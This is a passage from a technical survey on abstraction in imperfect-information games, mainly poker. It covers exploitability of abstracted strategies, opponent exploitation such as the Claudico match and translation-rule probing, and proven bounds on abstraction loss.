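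Refining only the opponent's abstraction from 5 buckets to 12 lowers exploitability from 317.1 to 234.4. Refining the player's to 12 as well raises it to 289.2. Designers who always give both players the same abstraction would see only the drop from 317.1 to 289.2 and miss the larger one.

A player with 5 buckets was less exploitable than one with 12 when both faced a 12-bucket opponent. Even a strategy with 5 buckets for the player and 8 for the opponent, at 283.4, was slightly less exploitable than one with 12 on each side. Bard and colleagues describe these results as the first abstraction pathologies found outside a toy game. The 12-bucket abstraction is not a strict refinement of the 5-bucket one, the kind Waugh and colleagues studied in Leduc, because it doesn't preserve all the boundaries between the 5-bucket groups. For a designer with spare memory, the important point is that a larger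 abstraction can do worse in a full-size game.

The same amount of memory can also produce very different strategies. Solving with 12 buckets for one side and 5 for the other takes 2,424 megabytes whichever side has more. The strategy is exploitable for 435.8 mbb/g and wins 19.0 on average if the player has more buckets, but is exploitable for 234.4 and loses 19.7 if the opponent does. Assuming a full-game opponent, with 12 buckets for the player, took 3,450 megabytes, which is less than the 4,708 for 12 buckets on each side.

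### Choosing an abstraction as a game

An abstraction's performance depends partly on what other designers choose. *Selecting Robust Strategies Based on Abstracted Game Models* (Veliz and Kiekintveld, 2015) treats this choice as a *meta-game*. Each player picks methods for abstracting the game, solving the abstracted game and translating the solution back to the original game, which determines the payoffs.

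In one example, two players have four actions each and use different abstractions, each of which leaves two actions per player. Each smaller game has a single equilibrium that is easy to find. But when both players follow their own solutions in the original game, each receives −10, the worst payoff available. Each player solved their abstract game correctly but did not predict what the other would do.

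Veliz and Kiekintveld ran tournaments with 18 agents and more than 300 games, at four levels of abstraction. Methods based on Nash equilibrium remained effective in zero-sum games but performed poorly in the two other classes tested. One simple abstraction, which kept the actions that earned most against a random opponent, sometimes gave the agents higher payoffs than no abstraction. Advice drawn from poker, which is zero-sum, may therefore not apply to games in which players share some interests.

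The twelve limit hold'em strategies also form a meta-game in which two designers each pick a strategy and their payoff is the result of the match. In equilibrium, both pick the strategy with 12 buckets on each side, because it beats each of the other eleven. This supports the competition teams' habit of using the same large abstraction for both players, as long as nobody enters a program designed to exploit them.

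### When each choice is reasonable

Bard and colleagues recommend assuming a fine-grained opponent when the worst case matters most, such as when people could be injured or killed. If other agents are unlikely to cause the worst case, they suggest using the memory for the player's own abstraction instead. Such agents were common in poker competitions. Ganzfried and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 programs that entrants described in 2010 played a fixed strategy and did not try to exploit opponents.

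The two tables allow a rough estimate of where the balance lies. Suppose a share $x$ of opponents play a perfect best response, while the rest resemble the nine strategies in the matches. A strategy with average winnings $w$ and exploitability $\varepsilon$ then earns

$$(1-x)\,w-x\,\varepsilon$$

The best choice always gives the player 12 buckets, but the best opponent to assume depends on $x$. If $x$ is below about 3%, it is best to assume an opponent with fewer buckets than the player. Between 3% and 12%, it is best to assume an opponent who also has 12 buckets, and above 12%, an opponent with the full game. Real attackers would usually win less than a best response, so it would take more of them to justify the safer choices. The estimate also depends on a field of closely related programs, and weaker or more varied opponents could shift it.

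A designer can also train against an attacker of limited skill. In *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) generalize CFR-BR by letting the opponent respond by rules other than best response. They prove that the player converges to the best strategy against a given rule if the responder never does better by reacting to a strategy the player isn't using. A best response within an abstraction meets this condition. They also trained strategies for a small poker game against a search program that learned from a limited number of samples. These strategies earned more against that program than an equilibrium strategy did.

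If the designer has records of how the opponent plays, a method called *Data Biased Response* can use them without assuming that the opponent will never change. The solver makes the opponent sometimes follow a model built from the records and lets it respond freely the rest of the time. The opponent follows the model more often in situations with more observations. The designer has to choose three abstractions, for the player, the opponent's free responses and the model.

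Bard and colleagues tested this on an opponent that used 8 buckets. They limited every counter-strategy to the same exploitability in the abstract game. With 10,000 or 100,000 observed hands, a 5-bucket model of the opponent led to higher winnings than an 8-bucket one, because the data were too sparse to fill 8 buckets. With ten million hands, the 8-bucket model did better. A 12-bucket model did poorly throughout. For the free responses, a finer abstraction generally made the counter-strategy less exploitable but somewhat reduced its winnings when there were few observations.

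The method also appeared to work against people. Johanson reports that the Alberta group built a counter-strategy from a million games that amateurs had played against Polaris for play money on a website. The counter-strategy won nearly three times as much per game as the 2008 version of Polaris, despite using a much coarser card abstraction. The two programs may have faced different players, so the comparison is only approximate.

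## What the opponent must know, and whether secrecy protects

Exploitability assumes an opponent who knows the player's whole strategy, but real opponents usually know less. Some know only the abstraction, meaning which situations the player treats alike and which actions its model leaves out. Others know nothing at first and have to learn by playing. Keeping a strategy secret helps only if opponents who know less win much less.

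Local Best Response (LBR) assumes full knowledge of the program's strategy. For each bet it considers, LBR looks up what the program would do with every possible hand, which no opponent at a poker table can do. The formula in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* implies that testing a program with 56 bet sizes can take 74,000 times as much computation as playing a hand normally.

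### Knowing only the abstraction

An opponent who knows only the abstraction can still be sure of some profit. Let $\Sigma_1^{\alpha}$ be the set of strategies that the player's abstraction allows. If the player has perfect recall, the minimax theorem gives

$$\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1\in\Sigma_1^{\alpha}}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\max_{\sigma_1\in\Sigma_1^{\alpha}}\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

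The right side is the most the player can guarantee. Because the two sides are equal, the opponent has a single strategy that holds the player to at most this amount, no matter which strategy in the set the player uses. The opponent therefore gains at least the unavoidable part of the exploitability without knowing any of the player's probabilities. This is why the attacker in the two-state game needed to know only about the merger.

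The same is true in Kuhn's game, where the merged cards are hidden from the opponent. If player I knows that player II treats the 1 and the 2 alike, player I can always bet the 3, bet the 1 two times in three, and pass with the 2 but call a bet two times in three. Player II then averages at most zero, however often they bluff or call with a low card. Player I normally loses 1/18 of a chip per game, so knowing about the merger is worth 1/18 of a chip. If player I also knows that player II never bluffs and calls only with the 3, a best response wins 1/6 of a chip per game, so knowing the strategy adds three times as much as knowing about the merger.

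Player I can lose more by acting on a wrong guess about the merger. If player II can in fact tell the 1 from the 2, they can always call with the 2 and fold the 1, and player I then loses 1/6 instead of 1/18.

In limit hold'em with ten perfect-recall buckets, an opponent who knows only the buckets can guarantee winning at most 92.6 mbb/g. A best response to the strategy that ordinary CFR computes for those buckets wins 305.0 mbb/g.

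### Why merged bets are easier to exploit than merged cards

Schnizlein and colleagues point out that knowing which bets a program merges is usually more useful than knowing which cards it merges, because opponents choose their own bets but not the cards.

The two small games show that this is a practical difference rather than one of principle. In both, the opponent profits from the merger alone, but only after solving a game in which the player has the abstraction and the opponent doesn't. That takes a huge computation in hold'em, whereas exploiting a translation rule requires only a simple habit, such as betting more with good hands.

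In an extreme case, an opponent bets one chip more than usual with its best hands and one chip less with the rest. It doesn't need to know where the program's boundaries are, because a change of one chip rarely crosses one. Schnizlein and colleagues gave this opponent the same stored strategy as the program it faced, so it would otherwise have broken even. It won \$0.15 per hand against hard translation and \$0.11 against soft translation. With a big blind of \$2, these are 75 and 55 mbb/g, more than a strong professional aims to win.

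Merged cards are also easier to exploit if the opponent can see them, like the public card in the Leduc abstractions.

### Finding a translation rule in a hundred hands

Schnizlein and colleagues also developed a method that estimates a hard translation rule with high accuracy within 100 hands. The opponent only needs to learn which bets get similar responses.

The earlier single-bet game shows how so few hands can be enough. The pot is 10 chips, and the program treats every bet as either 10 or 1,000. It calls half the time when it treats the bet as 10, but only one time in 101 when it treats it as 1,000. To find the boundary between the two, an opponent can make the same bet nine times and conclude that the program treats it as 10 if it calls at least twice. This test is wrong at most 2% of the time. Each test halves the range where the boundary could be, so ten tests narrow it from 990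 chips to one. The ten tests take 90 hands, and all ten are right more than 80% of the time.

Real poker doesn't repeat the same situation in every hand, which slows the search for the boundary. But an opponent rarely needs to know the exact boundary, and can start from the standard bet sizes that most programs use. Random translation removes the sharp boundary, but researchers have published the usual formulas, so an opponent who works out the program's bet sizes can calculate how it is likely to interpret any other bet.

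### How much an opponent can learn about a whole strategy

Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent without the complete strategy could win the full 135 mbb/g from the least exploitable of the 2010 programs. Their doubt is plausible for limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes and so leave no translation rule to exploit. A strategy covers many millions of information sets, and each hand reveals what the program does at only a few of them. The results are also so noisy that an opponent would struggle to tell which changes to its own play were working.

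Secrecy protects less in no-limit hold'em, where a player can exploit a serious flaw with one simple habit. PokeMinn and the opponent that ignored its own cards both won by large margins this way. The learned response of Timbers and colleagues is weaker evidence about secrecy, because it used the opponent's exact range, which requires access to the opponent's strategy.

### The match against Claudico

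The 2015 match tested how much skilled people could learn in two weeks. Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7, which had beaten every opponent in the 2014 competition by a statistically significant margin. Its stored strategy took several months to compute on 961 processor cores. Claudico faced Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Bjorn Li, four of the best players of heads-up no-limit hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt each set of cards twice, with a different professional on each side of the deal.

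The professionals beat Claudico by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or 91.6 mbb/g. Ganzfried calls the result relatively decisive and says it was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers built Claudico, called the match a statistical tie. The professionals were probably the better players, but the match doesn't prove it.

The poker professionals studied Claudico as they played it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), they played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. and on many nights spent several more hours reviewing the day's hands for weaknesses in its play. Claudico didn't track its opponents. In *Jason Les* (Pempus, 2015), an interview after the match, Les explains that the professionals could therefore repeat anything that worked without worrying that Claudico would adjust.

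According to Les, Claudico's abstraction included only certain bet sizes, and the program rounded others up or down. Once the professionals found odd sizes that it handled badly, they used them. Claudico made this kind of mistake in the two hands it misplayed after misreading a raise.

The other weakness came from treating different hands as the same. When Claudico computed a new strategy before the last round of betting, it grouped hands by their chance of winning. Ganzfried gives an example in which three of the public cards are spades. The three and two of clubs are as weak as the three of spades with the two of clubs, so Claudico put both hands in its worst bucket. But the hand with the spade is better for bluffing, because holding that card, which poker players call a *blocker*, makes the opponent less likely to have a flush.

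Claudico couldn't favour the better bluffing hand, and it sometimes bluffed with bets of more than ten times the pot. Les says that the professionals took advantage of this by calling more often when they held the card needed for the best possible flush, because Claudico then couldn't have that flush. This is an exception to the argument about merged cards, because the professionals could infer something about Claudico's cards from their own. They had also seen thousands of hands by then, so they knew more than which hands Claudico merged.

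It is unclear how much the bluffing cost. Claudico's developers removed the largest bets partway through the match because of the bluffing, but Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the professionals' analysis, those bets had been profitable.

We also can't tell from the match how much the professionals won by exploiting the abstraction and how much by playing better poker. Their 91.6 mbb/g is far less than the 3,180 or more that LBR could win from each of the competition programs in its main test. The comparison is rough because no one ran LBR on Claudico, but it fits the view that an opponent with full knowledge of a program's strategy can win far more than even experts who have two weeks to learn it.

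### Programs that learn from past hands

A program can also look for weaknesses during a match. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm model the opponent by adjusting a precomputed equilibrium strategy to match how often the opponent takes each action. Their program plays a best response to this model and updates both as the match continues. It can exploit weak opponents after a small number of hands because the model relies on the equilibrium strategy where it has no observations.

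*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a neural network to do this without building an explicit model. One part of the network summarizes each finished hand, and another reads all the summaries before the program acts. In training, the program played strong earlier versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and simple flawed players, such as one that always calls.

The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand against simple flawed players, some seen in training and some new. Murgoci and colleagues tested the same trained network with and without access to earlier hands. The last column averages the exact best-response values they list for each opponent.

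| Opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem, past hands hidden | AlphaExploitem, past hands visible | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc poker, access to past hands doubled the winnings. Against new opponents, the program won 60% of what a best response would, though it began each match without knowing whom it faced. It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy.

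These opponents were much easier to figure out than a program like Claudico. Nearly all followed a fixed rule short enough to state in a few lines, and many of the new ones were variations on those used in training. Murgoci and colleagues didn't test the program against strategies computed from an abstraction, whose mistakes are subtler and spread over many more situations. The results show that secrecy gives little protection to crude strategies in small games, but they don't show how long it would protect a competition program.

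A player who exploits others also becomes exploitable, as player I did by guessing wrongly about the merger. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) presents an algorithm that limits this risk for players whose own strategy comes from an abstraction. The algorithm first computes the worst average result the player's original strategy could have. Whenever the opponent's play gives the player more than this, the algorithm adds the difference to a budget. It plays a best response to its model of the opponent only when the budget covers the most that response could lose, and otherwise plays the original strategy.

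This keeps the player's expected total from falling below the original worst case. The guarantee is weak for a highly exploitable strategy, because its worst case is already poor. The guarantee also depends on knowing the worst case, which no one can calculate for full no-limit hold'em.

### Choosing among several abstractions at random

A designer might instead try to hide the abstraction by solving several and secretly choosing one at random for each game. Suppose the program plays strategy $\sigma^k$ with probability $w_k$. As in the argument for CFR-BR, a single reply to the mixture can't do more damage than a separate best reply to each part:

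$$\min_{\sigma_2}\sum_k w_k\,u_1(\sigma^k,\sigma_2)\;\ge\;\sum_k w_k\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma^k,\sigma_2)$$

Subtracting both sides from the value of the game shows that the mixture's exploitability is at most the weighted average of its parts:

$$\varepsilon\Big(\sum_k w_k\sigma^k\Big)\le\sum_k w_k\,\varepsilon(\sigma^k)$$

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. For that player, always choosing heads and always choosing tails each have an exploitability of 1. Choosing between them with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, even if the opponent knows both strategies and the probabilities.

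Only the current choice has to stay secret. If the program keeps the same strategy for a whole match, the opponent may work out which one it is using and win up to the average of the individual strategies' exploitabilities.

Mixing can't remove a weakness that all the parts share. If one reply wins at least $\delta$ more than the value of the game against every part, it also wins at least $\delta$ more against any mixture of them. By the minimax theorem, the exploitability of the best mixture is exactly the largest such $\delta$:

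$$\min_{w}\,\varepsilon\Big(\sum_k w_k\sigma^k\Big)=\max_{\sigma_2}\min_k\big[v_1-u_1(\sigma^k,\sigma_2)\big]$$

In the two-state game, for example, any mixture of strategies that merge L and R also merges them, so its exploitability is still at least 1/6.

The game with a single bet shows both effects. Program A treats every bet as either 10 or 1,000 chips, and program B treats every bet as 10, 200 or 1,000. Both use hard translation and call each of their own sizes at the right rate. The table gives the average number of chips that a bettor with a winning hand wins against each program and against an equal mixture of the two.

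| Bet | Program A | Program B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 99 | 59.5 | 14.7 | 37.1 |
| 447 | 14.4 | 31.3 | 22.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

The bettor can win 59.5 from A by betting 99 and 32.0 from B by betting 44, an average of 45.8. Against the equal mixture, the bettor has to choose one size without knowing which program will respond, and can win only 37.1. But both programs treat a bet of 44 as a bet of 10, so the bettor can win at least 32.0 against any mixture of them. The equal mixture can also lose more than B alone, so a designer who knows which program is less exploitable may do better using only that one.

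The 2008 version of Polaris had five component strategies with exploitabilities from 227.5 to 263.7 mbb/g. Choosing among them with equal probability for each game would limit exploitability to 242.4 mbb/g. The actual exploitability could be lower, but the strategies may well have shared many weaknesses, since three used abstract games of one size and the other two used smaller ones.

Soft translation is also a secret random choice, since the opponent can't see how the program has read a bet. When Lisý and Bowling tested it with LBR, they estimated the program's probabilities from separate samples, so LBR never had access to the reading the program was using. Even so, soft translation reduced LBR's winnings against the program with no card abstraction by less than a fifth. Every reading led to a reply from the same stored strategy, so the possible replies shared weaknesses.

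## Proven bounds on the loss from abstraction

Researchers can calculate a strategy's exploitability only after solving the abstraction, which may take months. A proven bound gives an upper limit on the loss in advance, using only the differences between the full game and the abstract one. Such bounds exist for many kinds of games, but they are usually much larger than the actual loss, and most don't cover the abstractions that the strongest poker programs used.

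### Merging without any loss

An abstraction is *lossless* if every equilibrium of the abstract game is also an equilibrium of the full game. Gilpin and Sandholm's algorithm builds lossless abstractions for games like poker, in which chance deals the players signals (such as cards) that rank from worse to better. It merges two signals only if every continuation after one has an equally likely counterpart after the other, with the same payoffs for every sequence of moves.

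The two kings in Leduc hold'em meet this condition, but a king and a queen don't. Two hands with the same average chance of winning may also fail it, since they can beat different opposing hands.

Lossless abstraction made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game that researchers had set as a challenge and whose game tree has 3.1 billion nodes. But Sandholm notes that bigger games are typically still too large to solve after lossless abstraction. In Texas hold'em, the savings come from treating the suits as interchangeable. Four suits can be rearranged in only 24 ways, so this shrinks the game by a factor of at most 24. The actual factor in limit hold'em is about 23, and the no-limit game would still have more than $10^{160}$ information sets.

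### Errors in payoffs and probabilities

Shrinking the game further requires merging situations that differ slightly. Sandholm and Singh proved bounds on the resulting loss for *stochastic games*, where all players see the current state and act at the same time. The players' actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state.

Let $h$ assign each state to an abstract state, and let $g_s$ assign each combination of the players' actions in state $s$ to a combination in the abstract game. With $k$ steps left to play, the largest error in any player's payoff is

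$$\varepsilon^R_k=\max_{i,s,a}\left|R_i(s,a)-R'_i(h(s),g_s(a))\right|$$

where $R_i$ is player $i$'s payoff in the full game and $R'_i$ the payoff in the abstract game. The error in the probabilities of moving to each abstract state $x'$ is

$$\varepsilon^T_k=\sum_{x'}\max_{s,a}\Big|\sum_{x\in h^{-1}(x')}T(s,a,x)-T'(h(s),g_s(a),x')\Big|$$

where $T$ and $T'$ are the two games' transition probabilities and $h^{-1}(x')$ is the set of states merged into $x'$. For any set of strategies in the abstract game, a player's expected total payoff differs between the two games by at most

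$$f_k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon^R_j+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}W_j\,\varepsilon^T_{j+1}$$

where $W_j$ is the most a player can expect in the abstract game with $j$ steps left. Sandholm and Singh then show that if the players follow an equilibrium of the abstract game in the full game, no player can gain more than $2kf_k$ by deviating alone. (The equilibrium must be *subgame perfect*, meaning that it is an equilibrium from every state onward.)

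In a game with one step, the bound is $2\varepsilon^R_1$. The factor of two arises as it does for a single agent, but the maxima here cover every combination of the players' actions, so the bound still holds when an opponent changes strategy.

The bound weakens quickly as games get longer. With ten steps and the same payoff error $\varepsilon^R$ at each, it is $200\varepsilon^R$. If the transition probabilities also have errors, the bound grows with the cube of the number of steps.

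### A smaller bound with a larger loss

A refinement can lower the bound and still make the strategy more exploitable. The game with two rows and four columns has only one step and no chance moves, so its bound is twice the largest payoff error. An abstraction must pair each column it leaves out with one it keeps. For example, the row player gets 0 or 6 in column d and 2 or 10 in column b, so pairing them gives an error of 4. The table uses the best pairing in each case.

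| Columns kept | Largest payoff error | Bound | Row player's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |
| b, c | 4 | 8 | 2.06 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 8 | 2.06 |
| a, b, d | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| a, b, c, d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding column c to column b lowers the bound from 12 to 8 but raises the exploitability from 0.33 to 2.06. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which only gives an upper bound on exploitability. Refining this abstraction can't raise the bound, because the designer can always keep the old pairings, but exploitability can still rise or fall within the bound until the bound reaches zero. The first bound of 12 is too high to be useful, since no payoff in the game is more than 10.

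The bound can also stay the same when a finer abstraction produces a worse strategy. In Sandholm and Singh's game of guarding two locations, the defender wrongly guards A because the abstract attacker can only go there. A coarser abstraction also removes the option of guarding A, so the defender stands between the locations, which is optimal in the full game. The largest payoff error is 2 in both abstractions, so the bound is 4 for each, although payoffs only range from 0 to 2.

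### Games with hidden information

In a game with hidden cards, the best move also depends on how likely each position in an information set is. Kroer and Sandholm proved a bound for such games in 2014, assuming perfect recall. It shows that an equilibrium of the abstract game is an *ε-equilibrium* of the full game, meaning that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, use it in this form:

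$$\varepsilon=\max_i\Big\{2\varepsilon^R_i+\sum_{k\in\mathcal H_i}\varepsilon^0_k W\Big\}+2\sum_{k\in\mathcal H_0}\varepsilon^0_k W$$

Here $W$ is the largest payoff in the game, $\mathcal H_i$ is the set of levels of the tree where player $i$ moves, and $\mathcal H_0$ is the set of levels where chance moves. The errors are:

- $\varepsilon^R_i$, the payoff error, which starts with the difference between each ending and its counterpart in the abstract game, then works back up the tree, taking the average at chance moves and the largest error at players' moves;
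- $\varepsilon^0_k$ at a player's level, the difference in how likely chance makes each position within an information set;
- $\varepsilon^0_k$ at a chance level, the difference in the probabilities of the next chance outcomes.

Unlike in the bound for stochastic games, the payoff error counts only once, however long the game is.

Suppose both players in Kuhn's game merge the 1 and the 2 into a single "low" card. The six deals then reduce to three equally likely ones: both players have a low card, only player I has the 3, or only player II has it. The chance probabilities match those of the full game. But when both players have a low card, a showdown in the abstract game pays zero on average, while in the full game one player wins up to 2 chips. This error of 2 occurs in a third of deals, so $\varepsilon^R_i=2/3$ and the bound is $4/3$ of a chip.

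In one equilibrium of the abstract game, player I always bets, while player II bets or calls only with the 3. Each player averages zero. In the full game, player II could gain 1/3 of a chip by also calling with the 2, and player I could gain 1/6 by passing with the 2 and folding it to a bet. The largest actual gain is 1/3 of a chip, a quarter of the bound. The bound is larger than the one chip a player would lose by folding every hand.

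### When similar payoffs are not enough

These theorems also restrict which positions a player can merge. Kroer and Sandholm explain that earlier bounds required matched endings to have the same sequence of moves and information sets in the abstract game. The Kuhn example meets this condition only because both players merge the low cards. If only player II merged them, player I could still play the 1 and the 2 differently, and the condition would fail.

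Kroer and Sandholm give an example of what can go wrong without it. Chance picks one of two situations, which both players can see. Player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 then decides whether player 1 gets a large payoff $v$ or nothing. Player 2 gets a tiny payoff $\varepsilon$ for choosing correctly, which means giving $v$ after left and nothing after right in the first situation, and the reverse in the second.

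Player 1 always gets $v$ if they can tell the two situations apart, but averages $v/2$ if they merge them, whatever strategy they use. This happens even though payoffs in the two situations never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The loss of $v/2$ remains when $\varepsilon$ is zero, because player 2 can still make the same choices in equilibrium.

This example relies on payoffs that do not sum to zero, but Kroer and Sandholm also construct a zero-sum example. In it, a player loses 1/2 by merging two information sets, even though the payoff error is zero. The opponent uses no abstraction and can control which positions occur in each of the merged sets.

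Their 2018 framework can account for such losses exactly. It compares the full game with the abstract game, first for removed actions and then for merged information, and adds up the differences in payoffs and in the probabilities of reaching each position. It was also the first to cover approximate equilibria, which matters because large abstract games can rarely be solved exactly. Under conditions like the earlier ones, a solver that stops at an $\varepsilon'$-equilibrium adds at most $\varepsilon'$ to the bound.

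The exact account depends on the computed strategy and on a best response to it in the full game, so it can help explain where a loss came from but can't predict the loss before anyone solves the abstraction. Anyone who has that best response can also measure exploitability directly.

### Bounds for players who forget

With imperfect recall, a player may reach the positions in an information set by making different moves, so the probability of each position depends partly on the player's own strategy. Kroer and Sandholm (2018) handle this in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* by adding up an error for every decision a player may face in one play of the game.

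An earlier bound, by Marc Lanctot and colleagues in 2012, applied only to strategies from CFR and added up an error for every information set in the game. In limit hold'em, that means adding more than $10^{14}$ errors, even though a player makes at most 12 decisions in a hand. The newer bound also allows merged positions to have somewhat different chance probabilities, whereas the earlier one required those probabilities to be proportional.

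Averaging errors over chance events also improves the bounds. In poker, a pair of aces has a different result from a pair of kings against at least one opposing hand, and the same is true of aces and twos. A bound based on the largest possible error therefore treats aces as equally far from kings and twos. Averaging over the opposing hands shows that aces are much closer to kings.

The bound is looser when players are allowed to forget, because it compares merged positions with each other rather than with an average. For the merger in Kuhn's game, it is $8/3$ of a chip, twice the bound for perfect recall. Equilibria are also hard to compute in games with imperfect recall, so Kroer and Sandholm prove a second version that requires only low regret at every information set, which CFR can achieve in the games they cover.

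One test of the bound used die-roll poker, in which each player antes one chip, then privately rolls a die before each of two betting rounds. The higher total wins. A player can have 36 pairs of rolls, which the abstraction groups in the last round. With one or two groups, the bound is larger than 13 chips, the most a player can lose in a game. With eight groups, it falls below the one chip lost by always folding. With eleven, it is zero, because two dice have only eleven possible totals.

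In another test, the dice had four sides and the two players' rolls were correlated. Kroer and Sandholm ran CFR on the abstractions with the lowest bounds. Even in the version with the strongest correlation, the two players could gain only about 0.25 of a chip in total by deviating. Across these games, the bound ranged from about equal to the actual gains to a hundred times as large.

### Continuous actions

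Some games allow any action in a continuous range, such as any bid in an auction. Kroer and Sandholm apply their 2014 bound to these games by selecting a finite set of actions and treating every other action as one of them. This requires the choices that follow to have the same structure after every action in the range, though payoffs and chance probabilities may vary.

If errors grow in proportion to distance and any continuous chance moves are uniform, evenly spaced points give the lowest bound. Suppose the payoff changes steadily by a total of $K$ across the range, and the designer picks $m$ evenly spaced points. No action is then more than $1/(2m)$ of the range from the nearest point, so the payoff error is at most $K/(2m)$ and the bound is $K/m$. For less regular errors, Kroer and Sandholm find the best points with an integer program, a standard method for optimization problems with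 whole-number choices.

The way of treating poker bets that gives the lowest bound isn't necessarily the best. In the game with a single bet, suppose the program keeps sizes of 10 and 1,000 chips. Treating each bet as the nearer size minimizes the payoff error, which is at most 495 chips. The bound is then 990, almost the bettor's entire stack. PokeMinn exploited this same translation rule. The bound accounts for how far payoffs can be wrong, but not for how often the program should call.

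### Finding the best abstraction

Finding the smallest abstraction that keeps the bound below a given limit is *NP-complete*, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known algorithm can find one quickly in every case. Sandholm and Singh prove NP-completeness even for a game with two players, one state and one step, where the only choice in building the abstraction is which actions to keep.

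In Sandholm and Singh's proof, an attacker picks one location, and each of the defender's actions protects a certain set of locations. The designer wants to keep only $k$ defender actions that together protect every location. This is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-complete. Sandholm and Singh also give a fast greedy method that merges similar actions and states, but its abstraction can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest possible one.

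Finding the best way to merge information is also NP-complete, even with a single player and a tree two moves deep. Kroer and Sandholm prove this by turning points on a plane into information sets, so that finding the best abstraction means finding the best way to cluster the points. But if the merged sets are all at one level, have payoffs on the same scale and are reached through players' moves rather than chance, a fast clustering method finds an abstraction whose bound on the loss is at most twice the lowest possible.

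Differences in scale can break this guarantee. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the best action, so it can make sense to rescale payoffs before comparing them. Consider three information sets with payoffs of (1, 2), (5, 11) and (10, 23). Multiplying the first pair by 5 gives (5, 10), which differs from the second by at most 1. Multiplying the second by 2 gives (10, 22), which differs from the third by at most 1. But multiplying the first by 10 gives (10, 20), which differs from the third by as much as 3. The first and third sets are therefore both close to the second without being close to each other.

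Most algorithms work on one level of the tree at a time, so they can miss even obvious lossless abstractions that require changes at several levels. Problems that are hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice. Sandholm and Singh point to integer programs that took less than a second to optimize one level of a different type of game abstraction.

### The bounds at the scale of real poker

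The bounds guarantee little for limit hold'em, as a rough calculation shows. A player can win or lose up to 24 big blinds in a game. Suppose each hand on the river shares a bucket with another hand, and one wins while the other loses against 1% of opposing hands. In the largest pots, their payoffs differ by 48 big blinds against those hands, or by 0.48 big blinds on average across all opposing hands.

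The imperfect-recall bound doubles this to 0.96 big blinds, or 960 mbb/g, and errors at earlier decisions would add to it. That is more than a player loses by folding every hand, and more than twice the exploitability of any 2010 competition program that researchers measured. The bound is this large because it is computed before the game is solved, so it must allow for players who always build the largest possible pot. Using the probabilities from a computed strategy would lower it.

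The strongest practical abstractions usually lack even a loose guarantee. Kroer and Sandholm note that the best card-grouping methods do not satisfy the condition on matching moves and information sets. These methods group hands by their chances of winning, without checking whether the opponent's abstraction also groups the corresponding positions together. Poker teams therefore had to rely on measured exploitability.

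### More players and shared interests

Kroer and Sandholm's theorems apply to any number of players and to payoffs that do not sum to zero. But an ε-equilibrium gives a player much less protection in those games. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $\sigma=(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be an ε-equilibrium. The value $v_1$ is at most what player 1's best response to $\sigma_2$ earns, so

$$v_1-\min_{\sigma_2'}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\le\Big[\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)-u_1(\sigma)\Big]+\Big[u_1(\sigma)-\min_{\sigma_2'}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\Big]\le2\varepsilon$$

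The two brackets are the amounts that player 1 and player 2 can gain by deviating alone, so player 1's strategy is exploitable for at most $2\varepsilon$.

With three players, this argument fails. Suppose each player secretly picks heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from both of the others' pays each of them 1. When everyone chooses at random, all three average zero and nobody can gain by deviating alone, so this is an exact equilibrium. But if two players always pick heads, a third who still chooses at random loses an average of 1 per game. No other strategy guarantees the third player a better result, because the other two could both pick whichever side that player chooses less often.

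Two players with shared interests can also do badly because they follow different equilibria. Suppose they each choose one of two meeting places and get 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise. Both going to the first place is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. If one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both get 0, even though each has solved the game correctly.

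The theorems bound how much each player would gain by deviating from the computed strategies while all the other players keep to theirs. Exploitability, as defined for two-player zero-sum games, has no direct equivalent in multi-agent games because there is no single value to compare a strategy's worst result with.

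## Adding detail during play

A fixed abstraction spreads its detail over the whole game, although a match visits only a tiny part of it. To put the detail where it matters, a solver can add actions while it is still computing the strategy, or a program can compute a new, more detailed strategy during play for the situation it has reached.

### Adding actions while solving

Designers have to choose bet sizes before they know which ones matter, and they can't find out without solving the game. *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) proposed starting with a coarse abstraction and using regret to decide which actions to add. Over $T$ iterations, CFR keeps the regret of actions in the abstraction from growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$. It doesn't limit the regret of an omitted action, which grows in proportion to $T$ if that action would keep earning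 more than the strategy being played.

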